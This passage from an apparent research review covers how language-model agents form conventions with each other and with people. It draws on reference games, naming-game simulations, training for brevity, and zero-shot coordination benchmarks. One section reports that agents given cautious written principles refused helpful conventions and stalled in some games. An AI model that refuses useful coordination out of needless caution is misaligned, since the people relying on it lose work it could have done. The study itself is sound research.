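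### Group size and network shape

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied the bias in much larger populations. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states, so they recorded each model's probability of choosing either word in every state. They then ran simulations from those probabilities without calling the model again. They tested four models on 11 pairs of words related to social stereotypes, such as "her" and "his".

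Interaction could strengthen a preference that single agents had, create one where they had none, or reverse it. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". Populations of Qwen and Phi agents tended to settle on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies.

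Chance mattered less in larger populations. The share of GPT-4o populations that chose "African" over "White" rose from 63 percent in the smallest groups shown to 100 percent in the largest. Above some size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) counts a regularity as a norm only if similar groups could end up with different ones, so a shared word above the threshold does not qualify. Lewis's less strict definition requires an alternative that people would want to follow if nearly everybody else did. Flint and colleagues found that the losing word is sometimes stable in this way, even though no population that starts with empty memories settles on it. Anagnou and Salge also point out that the experimenters awarded the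 points for matching. The games show that language models can sustain a convention when they earn points for following it, but not which conventions they would form without points.

In most of this work, every agent can meet every other. Passaro and colleagues placed the same recorded policies on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Agents with only four neighbours each still usually agreed, but the slowest case took about 12 times as long. The human groups on similar networks had not agreed. The comparison is loose because the simulations could run for up to 100,000 rounds, far longer than people could play.

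Fixed neighbours sometimes helped populations agree. Large Llama populations choosing between "young" and "old" never settled on one when any agent could meet any other, but always did when each agent kept the same four neighbours. When the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every interaction, the populations again failed to agree. Repeated contact can therefore help agents agree even when they do not know whom they are meeting, because neighbours come to have similar memories.

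The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention also depends on their positions in the network. Passaro and colleagues tested this with 10,000 agents on a network where a few hubs had many connections and most agents had few. The median share needed was about 3 percent when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16 percent when their positions were random, and 35 percent when they occupied the least connected positions. The order was the same for all four models, though the thresholds varied widely. The models are old by current standards, and each population consisted of copies of a single model, so the percentages may not carry over to the mixed groups of agents now in use.

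## Reference games that pair people with language models

The naming games among language models included no people, and every agent was a copy of the same model. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) used tangrams to compare three kinds of pair: two people, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5, and one person with GPT-5.

Each pair saw a grid of ten figures and played 50 turns, in five blocks that each covered every figure once. The director typed a description, and the matcher chose a figure without replying. Both then saw which figure the director had meant and which the matcher had picked. They swapped roles after each turn. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the 109 student participants, plus notes on how to format its answers. The students did not know whether their partner was a person.

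Word overlap in the table is the number of distinct words that two successive descriptions of a figure share, divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. "The ice skater with two arms" and "the ice skater" share three of six distinct words, so their overlap is 0.5.

| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | Person and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, first block | 81% | 56% | 54% |
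| Correct choices, last block | 93% | 99% | about 70% |
| Words per description, first block | 20 | 58 | in between |
| Words per description, last block | 6 | 56 | about 30 |
| Word overlap, start | 0.23 | highest of the three | 0.23 |
| Word overlap, end | 0.43 | about twice as high as for people | 0.30 |
| Descriptions that only compare the figure to something | 68% | 5% | 24% |
| Descriptions that only list shapes | 12% | 38% | 23% |

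Pairs of people shortened their descriptions much as pairs in earlier experiments had. Pairs of models reached 86 percent accuracy by the second block and 99 percent by the fourth, but kept writing almost as much as at the start. Mixed pairs improved slightly on all three measures, but still chose wrongly about 30 percent of the time at the end.

Jones and colleagues found several differences that may have hindered the mixed pairs. People wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, which left less pressure to shorten. GPT-5 mostly described the triangles and squares in a figure, while people said what the figure looked like, and GPT-5 often did not adopt the short names people proposed. Directors generally reused more of a description if it had worked the last time. GPT-5 did this with another copy of itself, but there was no reliable evidence that it did so when the matcher was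 a person.

### Making the model sound more like a person

Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether the trouble was only a matter of style. They told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. A description might start as "leaping dancer" plus a list of limbs and triangles, and end as just "leaping dancer". They compared 39 mixed pairs using this prompt with 39 using the old one and 32 pairs of people.

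With the new prompt, messages in mixed pairs became as short as those between people, and 53 percent of descriptions were pure comparisons. Accuracy rose a little, but both accuracy and word overlap stayed well below the levels in human pairs. GPT-5 also reused more of a description after it had worked.

Suspicion that the partner is an AI does not seem to explain the remaining gap. In the first experiment, 83 percent of the students who played with GPT-5 thought it was an AI, so they may have treated it differently. With the human-like prompt, 59 percent thought it was a person, yet the pairs still did worse than pairs of people. People do seem to adapt to models in other settings. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026), a study of chat logs, found that users adjusted their style to a language model about as much as people do to each other, though adopting a partner's style is easier than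 adopting their view of a tangram.

Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to interpret the figures in similar ways before they can develop shared names for them. If GPT-5 interprets a figure as a leaping dancer and a person sees someone kneeling, a shorter name gives the person even less information for identifying it. This problem was less likely to arise for mixed pairs in the invented-word game of Kouwenhoven and colleagues, because the objects differed only in shape, colour and number.

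The remaining gap may also be due to how the human-like prompt was developed. Jones and colleagues tested versions on pairs of models and revised the prompt until the descriptions looked human. They did not revise it to help people understand GPT-5. A prompt developed with human partners might close more of the gap, for instance by telling the model to adopt any name that its partner has used successfully.

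### A longer task in which model pairs got worse

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) got a different result for pairs of models. They closely followed the original matching task, but the partners typed their messages, 12 pictures of baskets replaced the tangrams, and the matcher's set included a few extra baskets. The partners could exchange as many messages as they liked in each of four rounds, and the same partner was the director throughout. The model was GPT-5.2, set to answer without a separate reasoning stage.

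| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Baskets placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | Rose from 80% to over 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | Fell from 92% to 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | Started at 85%, then fell by about 15 points per round |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four at the start, with no improvement |

Some of the decline came from errors unrelated to names. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, or described one that the matcher had already placed. In one game, the target was a plain bucket-shaped basket, but the director clearly described one shaped like a cat's head. The person understood the description and placed the cat basket, so the pair lost the point.

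But the names also kept changing. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, its descriptions shared fewer and fewer words with those from the previous round, so the matcher had to interpret new wording for familiar baskets. Some matchers asked questions at first and then gave up.

Pairs in which a person directed a model exchanged far more words and messages than any other group. One director called a basket a front-facing rabbit, and the model asked whether it had little feet. The director said yes and mentioned the feet in later rounds. By the last round the director had dropped the rabbit's red eyes as unnecessary, but the model put them back in its confirmation. Pairs of people used fewer words. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket, and another could refer to one as "the one we worked hard on last time".

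Why did pairs of models improve in one experiment and get worse in the other? The tasks made different demands:

- **Keeping track.** In the tangram game, a program showed the director one target at a time. The basket director had to work through a list of 12 in the right order.
- **Roles.** Tangram partners alternated, so a model soon had to describe figures that its partner had already described, and could copy the wording. Basket partners kept their roles.
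- **Feedback.** Tangram partners saw the right answer after every description. Basket partners had to place a whole set before the round ended.
- **Room to improve.** Model pairs started at 56 percent with the tangrams and 92 percent with the baskets.

The models' reasoning settings also differed. GPT-5 used low reasoning in the tangram game, while GPT-5.2 used none in the basket game. When Zeng and colleagues turned reasoning on in follow-up games, model pairs placed 92 to 100 percent of the baskets correctly in the last round. They ran each setting only once or twice and still see no sign of common ground, because accuracy did not rise steadily and the messages stayed long. However, a pair that starts with only one basket wrong has little room to improve. The falling scores may therefore reflect the long task and the lack of reasoning more than an inability to agree on names.

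In both experiments, pairs of a person and a model did worse than pairs of people, whether or not the partners could ask questions and whether or not they swapped roles.

### Do model pairs agree, or start out alike?

People who have never talked to each other still share some words when they describe the same figure. To measure how much overlap comes from a shared history, Wang and colleagues built a control from people who had not played together. They matched a round from one pair with a round from another pair that involved the same figure at nearly the same point in the game and, where possible, had a similar number of messages and the same outcome. They then paired the director from one round with the matcher from the other, as if the two had been talking.

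Suppose one pair of people settles on "the batman" and another on "arms-up guy" for the same figure. Each pair reuses its own name, but the two names share no words, so the overlap disappears when rounds from different pairs are mixed. If two pairs of models both describe the figure as a three-pronged crown on a low rectangle, the overlap remains.

Wang and colleagues applied this control to the KTH Tangrams games between people and to an adapted version played by 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents. They counted how often a player's messages contained at least one word or phrase that both partners used. Among people, this happened about one time in five in real pairs and rarely in made-up pairs, with odds almost seven times as high in the real pairs. For GPT-5, the average was 98 percent in both real and made-up pairs, so the models' word overlap gave no evidence that they had adapted to each other.

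The measure could hardly have shown such an adaptation, though, because GPT-5's messages averaged about 59 words or word pieces, compared with 7 for people, and a message that long almost always contains something the partner has also said. By a finer count of the shared wording in each round, real model pairs shared slightly more than made-up ones during the middle rounds. The models also had little chance to develop names for the figures. Each session stopped as soon as a model revealed a figure's hidden label, so each figure was the target fewer than two times per session on average, compared with almost four for people.

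The gap for people may also be somewhat too large. Real human pairs played 78 rounds on average, while the made-up pairs had fewer than ten, so they had less chance to build up a list of shared words. Comparing the length of descriptions the first and second time a figure came up is simpler and avoids these problems. People shortened their descriptions by 47 percent, and GPT-5 shortened its by 4 percent.

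These findings weaken one argument that Jones and colleagues make for conventions between models, which is that high word overlap is a sign that two copies of GPT-5 had aligned with each other. GPT-5 would probably produce much the same 56-word description for a partner it had never met, so the overlap is weak evidence of alignment.

The rise in accuracy is stronger evidence. If the two copies had needed only their common training to understand each other, they should have done well from the start, but the matcher chose the wrong figure 44 percent of the time in the first block. They must have learned something from the game. They may have learned only which descriptions went with which figures, since both players saw the right figure after every turn. A matcher with the earlier turns in its prompt can find the description most like the new one and pick the same figure. This relies on precedent,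 as Lewis's conventions do, but it need not be a conceptual pact, because it might work equally well with a copy from another pair.

Researchers could test whether model pairs build private conventions by swapping partners between pairs after the last block. If accuracy fell back towards 56 percent, the pairs would have built private conventions. If it stayed near 99 percent, they would have learned descriptions that any copy of the model tends to produce. Neither team did this. This test, or the control of Wang and colleagues, would work best in the games with the human-like prompt, because short names are much less likely to overlap by accident.

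### Pairs of different models

Games between two copies of a model are a form of self-play. In a few follow-up games, Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with other companies' models. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the pairs placed 83 to 92 percent of the baskets correctly at first but only 50 percent by the fourth round, whichever model directed. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, they started at 25 to 33 percent and ended at 63 percent with one model directing and 8 percent with the other. Every combination did worse than two copies of GPT-5.2. This fits the idea that copies benefit from starting out alike, but one or two games per combination are too few to show how large the benefit is. So far, most of the findings about language models in these experiments are about GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

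A group experiment with another model supports the same idea. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and agents based on the model Qwen2.5-VL describe the same tangram for 40 rounds. In each round, players met a random partner, wrote their descriptions separately, and then saw their partner's description and a similarity score. Before anyone had interacted, the agents' descriptions were more similar to each other than the people's were.

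When agents made up an eighth of the group, its members converged on human-style comparisons, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". When agents made up three quarters, the group converged just as strongly on descriptions in terms of triangles and squares, and the share of comparisons was 5 percent instead of 80. Agreement was weakest when a third of the members were agents, at 23 percent below that of an all-human group. In the early rounds, people adopted more of their partners' wording than the agents did, so a large enough block of similar agents could pull the group towards its own style of description.

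Nobody in this game had to identify a figure, so Chen and colleagues measured agreement on wording rather than understanding. The result for the smallest share is also based on only three agents. Still, the experiment shows that a mixed group can reach agreement largely because one side starts out more uniform and changes less.

### Training a model to shorten its descriptions

Typing a 56-word description takes a person time and effort, but a model is under no such pressure to be brief unless its training or instructions penalise length. In 2024, Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi tested several models in games with four photographs. The models often understood descriptions as they grew shorter, but seldom shortened their own when acting as speakers.

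Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a speaker to do this using only simulated games between models. They started from Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and proceeded as follows:

1. Show a speaker model and a listener model the same four images, and pick one as the target.
2. Have the speaker produce four different descriptions of the target, taking into account everything that has happened in the game so far.
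3. Let the listener guess separately from each description.
4. Find the shortest description that led to a correct guess. This is the preferred one.
5. Pair it with every description that was longer or led to a wrong guess.
6. Pick one of the four attempts at random, add it to the record of the game, and go on to the next target.
7. After several hundred games, train the speaker to make the preferred description in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

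In symbols, if $u_1, \dots, u_4$ are the descriptions of target $c$, $|u_j|$ is the number of words in $u_j$, and $l_j$ is the listener's guess, the preferred description is

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u_j:\; l_j = c} |u_j|.$$

Suppose the four descriptions have 12, 9, 6 and 3 words, and the listener understands all but the shortest. The six-word description is then preferred to the other three. Later in the game, the listener has seen the figure described before and may understand the three-word description, which would then be preferred. The speaker can therefore learn to shorten its descriptions as the game goes on, even though the training never compares descriptions from different rounds.

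The same example shows why rewarding only success or only brevity is not enough. If training rewards only success, the three longer descriptions all score higher than the three-word one, but the speaker has no reason to choose six words over twelve. If training rewards only brevity, the three-word description scores highest even though it failed.

Vaduguru and colleagues then tested the trained speakers with human listeners, using photographs and tangrams that the models had not seen in training. Each listener played 20 turns with the speaker trained on both goals and 20 with another model. The table shows how the results for the speaker trained on both goals changed over a game.

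| | Photographs | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|
| Length of messages | 41% shorter | 29% shorter |
| Correct choices | about 15% more | 27% more |
| Listeners' responses by the fourth repetition | 52% faster | 35% faster |

Some of the gain in speed comes from practice, since listeners get to know the images. But the last time an image came up, people also responded faster to this speaker than to the other models, although they had practiced equally with each. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7 percent over the game. Vaduguru and colleagues tested the speaker trained only for brevity with model listeners rather than people. With photographs, those listeners did little better than guessing.

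*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), by Hua, Wang and Artzi, takes its examples from people instead of simulated games. The researchers searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters first mention at length and later mention more briefly. They trained the models Gemma and Llama to prefer the short form for a repeated mention and the long form for a first one. They also taught the models to write a special marker before each repeated mention, to keep them from shortening too early.

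The test was a text game in which one model had to describe one of four everyday items, such as a dustpan, to another model without naming the item. Over six rounds, Gemma's messages shrank by 26 percent, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama's by 14 percent, from 48 to 42. Accuracy rose as the messages got shorter, and the training hardly affected the models' scores on a general test. The models had been trained on television dialogue and never on this game, so they had learned something more general than how to play it.

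They still used longer descriptions than people, who got down to 17 characters. Hua and colleagues got this figure from 200 games in which people described the items to GPT-4o without knowing that it was a model. People can therefore settle on short names with a model as the listener, at least for everyday items. But the figure leaves out the 35.5 percent of speakers who kept changing their descriptions, some of whom thought this was part of the task. Vaduguru and colleagues found similar speakers in their human games, 9 of 30 with photographs and 6 of 12 with tangrams. Many speakers, but not all, steadily shorten their descriptions, and whether they do depends partly on how they understand the instructions.

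In all these training studies, one partner did all the describing. The people who played with the trained speakers could only click on an image, so they could learn the model's names but could not suggest their own. The mixed tangram pairs in Jones and colleagues' study had a harder task because each partner had to use names that made sense to the other. A model that has learned to shorten its own descriptions may still fail to reuse a person's name for a figure, such as "ice skater", when its turn comes to describe it.

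No one changed the listener in the middle of a game, either. Each trained speaker was given the record of only one listener, and learned to be brief about anything in that record. If the record stayed in the prompt when a new listener took over, the speaker might keep using short names that the new listener had never heard. People usually return to fuller descriptions when they get a new partner.

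## Coordination tests of language-model agents that have never met

In the game Cat and Dog, Alice can't fall back on a long English description, as a language model can when it identifies a tangram for a stranger. She can only use the bulb, remove the wall or end the game. Hayler and colleagues used this game and eight other small ones to test whether language-model agents notice this kind of problem and find a way around it.

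The tests used two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the rules, its role and what has happened so far, and chooses one move at a time. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a short program for each player, and the programs then play without help from the model. Both were told they would play with independently made partners and should aim to score well with them.

The table gives average scores for code agents based on Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Self-play pairs the two programs that a model wrote together.

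| Game | What the players must do | Self-play | Same model, separate runs | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal an animal or pay to show it | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Play a similar game for ten rounds | 96 | 76 | 25 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted signals | The same, but the sender cannot see which signal appears | 73 | 55 | 51 |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal one of two cards, with one best code | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
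| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | The same, with two equally good codes | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Narrow Tunnel | Pass each other where only one fits | −11 | −24 | −22 |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long | −185 | −86 | −147 |
| Matrix Game | Choose a row and a column that pay off together | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Permuted Levers | Match levers that each player sees under different numbers | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

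Narrow Tunnel shows how two sensible programs can clash. Hayler and colleagues based it on a video of two Waymo robotaxis at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. In a program written by Claude Opus 4.5, the player heading right waits, while in one written by GPT-5.2, that player goes first. If Claude's program controls the player heading right and GPT's controls the other, both wait. If the programs swap directions, both players try to enter the narrow spot and neither gets in.

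Low scores can also have other causes. In Brittle Bridge, some programs collapsed the bridge even with the partner they were written for. In Permuted Levers, programs did better with strangers, probably because two players with the same rule can keep switching to each other's lever and never match.

### Opposite conventions that both seem natural

Text agents explain their moves, so Hayler and colleagues could see how a failure happened. In one game of Cat and Dog, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice. It recognised that there was "no inherent reason" to prefer either code and that removing the wall would guarantee 5 points, but it chose to signal for the chance of 10, reasoning that "on" usually goes with the first option, cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, called "light on = dog" the natural convention because switching on a light resembles a warning, and did not consider declining to guess.

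Gemini used its code consistently enough to coordinate with itself. Other models had no usable code. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually played safely, removing the wall as Alice and declining to guess from the bulb as Bob.

If each model had a stable idea of which code is natural, it should do well when it knows that its partner is an identical copy. Hayler and colleagues added this information to the prompt, and the models did worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75 percent of the time to about 5 percent, and otherwise switched on the light regardless of the animal. It acted as if its copy would understand the signal, but the light gave the copy no information about which animal was present.

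More reasoning did not reliably help. When GPT-5 mini had more room to reason, its average score fell from 3.23 to 0.86, because it more often concluded that a shared convention existed. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to removing it 74 percent of the time, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol's removal rate rose only from 6 to 11 percent.

### When names and word order help

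Reinforcement-learning agents usually receive a game as numbers, whereas language models also receive the names of its options. Calling the signals "red light" and "blue light" instead of "on" and "off" made the GPT models remove the wall more often, although the payoffs were the same.

Code agents often tried to break ties by order, matching the first animal with the first signal. This works only if both sides use the same order. Some programs put "on" before "off" and matched "on" with "cat", while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and matched "off" with "cat". A German description could also reverse the animals, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) alphabetically.

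The two versions of Tiny Hanabi show the benefit and the danger of relying on the order of labels. The first player holds card 1 or 2 and plays A, B or C. The second player sees that choice and then picks from the same three letters. If both play B, they earn a safe 8 points, while other combinations earn between 0 and 10. In the fixed version, the first player can signal card 1 with A and card 2 with C, or the other way round. Programs from different models mostly chose A for 1, and averaged 9.5 points. Players trained with methods that ignore names would take the safe 8.

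In the original version, only the reverse code earns 10 every time. One GPT-5.2 program used it, but a Claude Opus 4.5 program signalled card 1 with A and card 2 with B because this seemed natural. Programs from different models averaged 6.5, less than they would have earned by always playing B. The same conflict arose in a game where one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the others and another had a big red arrow on it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the one with the higher payoff.

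Text agents used meaning more successfully in the Hint-Guess game, where each card has a number and a letter. The hinter shows one of their own cards to indicate a target card in the guesser's hand. If the guesser holds 1A and 2B and the hinter holds 1A and 3C, the hinter would show 1A to indicate 1A, so showing 3C must mean 2B. Text agents made such inferences and did about as well as people had in an earlier study.

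Code agents did poorly because they tended to sort both hands and match cards by position. A text agent occasionally made the same mistake. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a 1C to indicate a 1C, but Grok 4.1 Fast picked a 2A because both cards came second in their sorted hands.

### Shared written principles

Hayler and colleagues then gave the agents a short set of written principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. Developers would agree on the text in advance without discussing any particular game. The principles resemble the high-level ideas that Treutlein and colleagues would let designers share.

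In the hand-written version, an agent is told to reject any plan that depends on an arbitrary convention. It checks whether an equivalent signal could replace the one it plans to use and whether two interchangeable players could swap roles. The table shows how average scores changed when two copies of a text agent received this advice.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 → 5.00 | 4.50 → 5.00 |
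| Matrix Game | 0.62 → 0.97 | 0.78 → 0.84 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 7.38 → 8.22 | 8.92 → 7.64 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 95.80 → 50.00 | 82.71 → 50.00 |

In Cat and Dog, the agents now always removed the wall. They did the same in every round of Ad-Hoc Conventions, even though they could have used the early rounds to establish a code. This is under-coordination, refusing to form a convention when it would help. In Brittle Bridge, Grok's average improved greatly because fewer bridges collapsed, but its share of failed games rose from 14 to 30 percent as each player waited for the other to go first. The advice ruled out arbitrary roles, which players need to play this game well.

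The principles helped code agents in Cat and Dog, where the average score across models rose from −0.5 to 4.5, but in few other games. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the average fell from 9.5 to 7.1. Using A for 1 is arbitrary by the principles' own test, so the principles discouraged a convention that had been working.

Examples of good play were less reliable than written principles. Hayler and colleagues showed four models successful play from three other games, then had them play Cat and Dog in all 16 pairings. Several pairs still guessed wrong. With the written principles, every pair earned 5 points in every game, although each pair played only five games.

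The researchers also automated the search for better principles:

1. GPT-5.4 proposes a change to the current text, such as adding or rewording a sentence.
2. Grok 4.1 Fast writes programs for Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge, and a language model acting as critic revises them to fit the text.
3. Programs from separate runs play together. The new text survives if it improves their scores and no other candidate does at least as well in both games and better in one.

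After 20 rounds, the search produced a one-sentence instruction to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations by the partner and avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. The instruction does not forbid conventions outright. It improved Grok's average as a text agent more than the hand-written version did, and slightly improved play between programs from different models. It did not improve play between separate programs from the same model for models other than Grok. Neither version raised text agents' scores in Hanabi reduced to three colours and three ranks.

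### Programs that agents test before meeting a partner

Chirra and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and let them revise their programs. Each model worked in its own company's coding tool, such as Codex or Claude Code, where it could edit files and run code. Each agent received the rules, the goal and a blank program template, but could not see the game's source code or use the internet. It had two hours to write a program, test it in self-play and improve it.

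The agent never met another agent's program during this time. The instructions said that self-play scores could reveal basic mistakes but were not the goal, and warned against private conventions. Each model completed six separate runs with differently worded prompts, so that programs would not agree merely because they came from the same text. The finished programs then played without help from the model.

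The table gives self-play scores, then scores between separate runs, for four OvercookedV2 kitchens. The first score column shows the best result between separate runs among the training methods Gessler and colleagues had tested.

| Kitchen | Best earlier method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination, simple | 46 | 149 / 129 | 139 / 130 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
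| Grounded coordination, ring | 6 | 152 / 133 | 147 / 130 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Demo cook, simple | 112 | 207 / 174 | 198 / 197 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo cook, wide | 62 | 185 / 162 | 202 / 193 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |

All four models also beat the 132 points that the joint-attention method of Benintendi and colleagues later reached in the simple demo cook kitchen.

The programs did well with strangers mostly by avoiding private codes. In one GPT-6 Astra program for the simple grounded coordination kitchen, the cook who knows the recipe presses the button when a new batch is due or when the partner adds the wrong ingredient. It also estimates how fast the partner works so that it doesn't incur the button's penalty too often. In a Claude Opus 5 program for the simple demo cook kitchen, the cook who cannot see the recipe looks at what is already in the shared pot and fetches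 more of it.

The gains were also large in Yōkai. The table gives average scores between separate runs.

| Version | Best earlier method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cards, perfect memory | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| 9 cards, imperfect memory | 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| 16 cards, perfect memory | 0.0 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

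Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in the nine-card game with imperfect memory, but they played only 25 games.

Programs written by different models also worked together. In every OvercookedV2 and Yōkai setting that Chirra and colleagues tested, pairs from different models scored higher than separate runs of the best earlier method had scored with each other. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the strongest pair. Success between different models is better evidence of zero-shot coordination than success between runs of one model, though different models may share habits because they learned from similar human text.

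### Why the newer agents did better

To separate the effect of the model from that of revision, Chirra and colleagues also had three models write a program in a single step, as Hayler and colleagues had done. The table compares scores between separate runs for the single-step and revised programs. GPT-5.6 Luna is the weakest of the three models.

| Game | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
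|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination, simple | 3 → 82 | 130 → 129 | 132 → 137 |
| Demo cook, simple | 56 → 85 | 88 → 174 | 151 → 191 |
| Yōkai, 9 cards, perfect memory | 0.3 → 0.7 | 3.6 → 4.7 | 5.7 → 7.3 |
| Hanabi | 7.0 → 13.2 | 15.7 → 18.7 | 18.9 → 19.4 |

In nine of ten games, GPT-6 Astra's single-step programs already beat the strongest reinforcement-learning method. Revising the programs improved on the single-step result in 25 of 30 comparisons across the three models. The agents needed results from actual play to improve this often. With the coding tool but no results yet, the first program an agent submitted for testing beat the single-step program in only eight comparisons.

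However, newer models do not always detect that a convention is missing. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely removed the wall as a text agent in Cat and Dog, yet its programs did well in the grounded coordination kitchens. One reason may be that the safe option loses relatively fewer points in the kitchen. A correct delivery there earns 20 points, a wrong one loses 20, and pressing the button loses 5. Ignoring the time each option takes, a private signal has a higher expected score than the button only if the partner's chance of understanding it is above 7/8, compared with 3/4 in Cat and Dog. Chirra and colleagues did not run their agents on the nine small games, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to them.

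The goal in the prompt can also affect whether models write compatible programs or ones that rely on private conventions. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the best possible self-play score instead, stronger models wrote programs that scored higher in self-play but had a larger gap between their self-play scores and their scores with programs from separate runs.

Another possible explanation is that the models read about OvercookedV2 during training. Chirra and colleagues tested this by asking them to name the six standard kitchens, describe the coordination problems and draw the layouts. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the kitchens. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 named all six, but no model drew a layout exactly. GPT-6 Astra earned 10 percent of the available marks and Claude Fable 5.1 earned 66 percent, yet their programs coordinated about equally well.

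This makes it unlikely that Astra's results came from memorised solutions. It is weaker evidence against prior knowledge in general, since a model may have learned useful strategies without being able to recall their source.

Chirra and colleagues therefore added two new kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, whose layouts the models could not have memorised. In Block Grid, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 90 when paired with themselves but 31 when paired with agents from separate training runs, while GPT-6 Astra's corresponding scores were 74 and 66. In Pipeline Cook, the self-play agents scored 80 and 36, and GPT-6 Astra scored 81 and 77. The rules of the game were unchanged, however, and general knowledge of cooking games might still have helped the models.

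### Giving agents human conventions in writing

In Hanabi, players who avoid private conventions still score lower if they use hints only for their literal meaning. With no conventions in the prompt, the four leading models' programs averaged 18.7 to 19.5 across separate runs, well below the 24 or more of the best trained networks.

The developers of the AH2AC2 bots had already tried giving a language model the H-group conventions, a written system that some human players use. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) describes how they put the rules, the conventions and the current state of the game into the prompt and asked for a move, so the model had to interpret the conventions afresh on every turn. Chirra and colleagues instead gave their coding agents the documentation for the basic level of the H-group system, which the agents turned into a program before play.

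One convention in that system concerns the "chop", the oldest unhinted card in a player's hand, which the player would normally discard next. A hint about this card may mean "play it" or "save it". A program written by GPT-6 Astra considers both meanings and uses the cards on the table to narrow them down. If no ordinary interpretation fits, it checks whether the hint means that the player should play another hinted card first.

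The table shows average scores with two kinds of partner, before and after the agents received the conventions.

| Model | With the Will-Hanabi bot | With the AH2AC2 bots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.42 → 18.54 | 15.53 → 16.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.38 → 18.21 | 18.60 → 17.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 → 19.98 | 17.02 → 17.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 → 20.25 | 19.34 → 18.17 |

With the written conventions, Claude Fable 5.1 scored close to 21.05, which is what the Will-Hanabi bot scores when it plays with itself. The conventions made little consistent difference with the AH2AC2 bots, which learned from human games. Written conventions help more with partners who follow them than with people who play another way.

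Even without the text, Claude Fable 5.1 scored far higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than off-belief learning did, at roughly 5 points. Prior knowledge is a likely reason. When asked about the basic H-group conventions, the model earned 86 percent of the marks for recalling them and 69 percent for applying them to example hands.

In three-player games, the agents also learned a difficult move called a finesse. One player hints at a card that cannot be played yet, and the next player infers that they hold the missing card and plays it. Chances for the simplest kind of finesse arose on less than half a percent of turns. GPT-6 Astra's programs completed 32 percent of these with the conventions and none without them. The Will-Hanabi bot completed 48 percent.

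Weaker models could not always turn the text into a working program. GPT-5.6 Luna's average across separate runs fell from 13.2 to 0.9 when it received the conventions.

### Combining written conventions with training

A program can follow a written rule exactly but may struggle to keep track of everything that a long series of hints implies. Neural networks learn to do this over billions of moves of practice. The combined method of Chirra and colleagues, described earlier, trains a network in high-entropy self-play with an added incentive to agree with the program. The network minimises

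$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hybrid}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a_{\text{code}} \mid \tau)\right].$$

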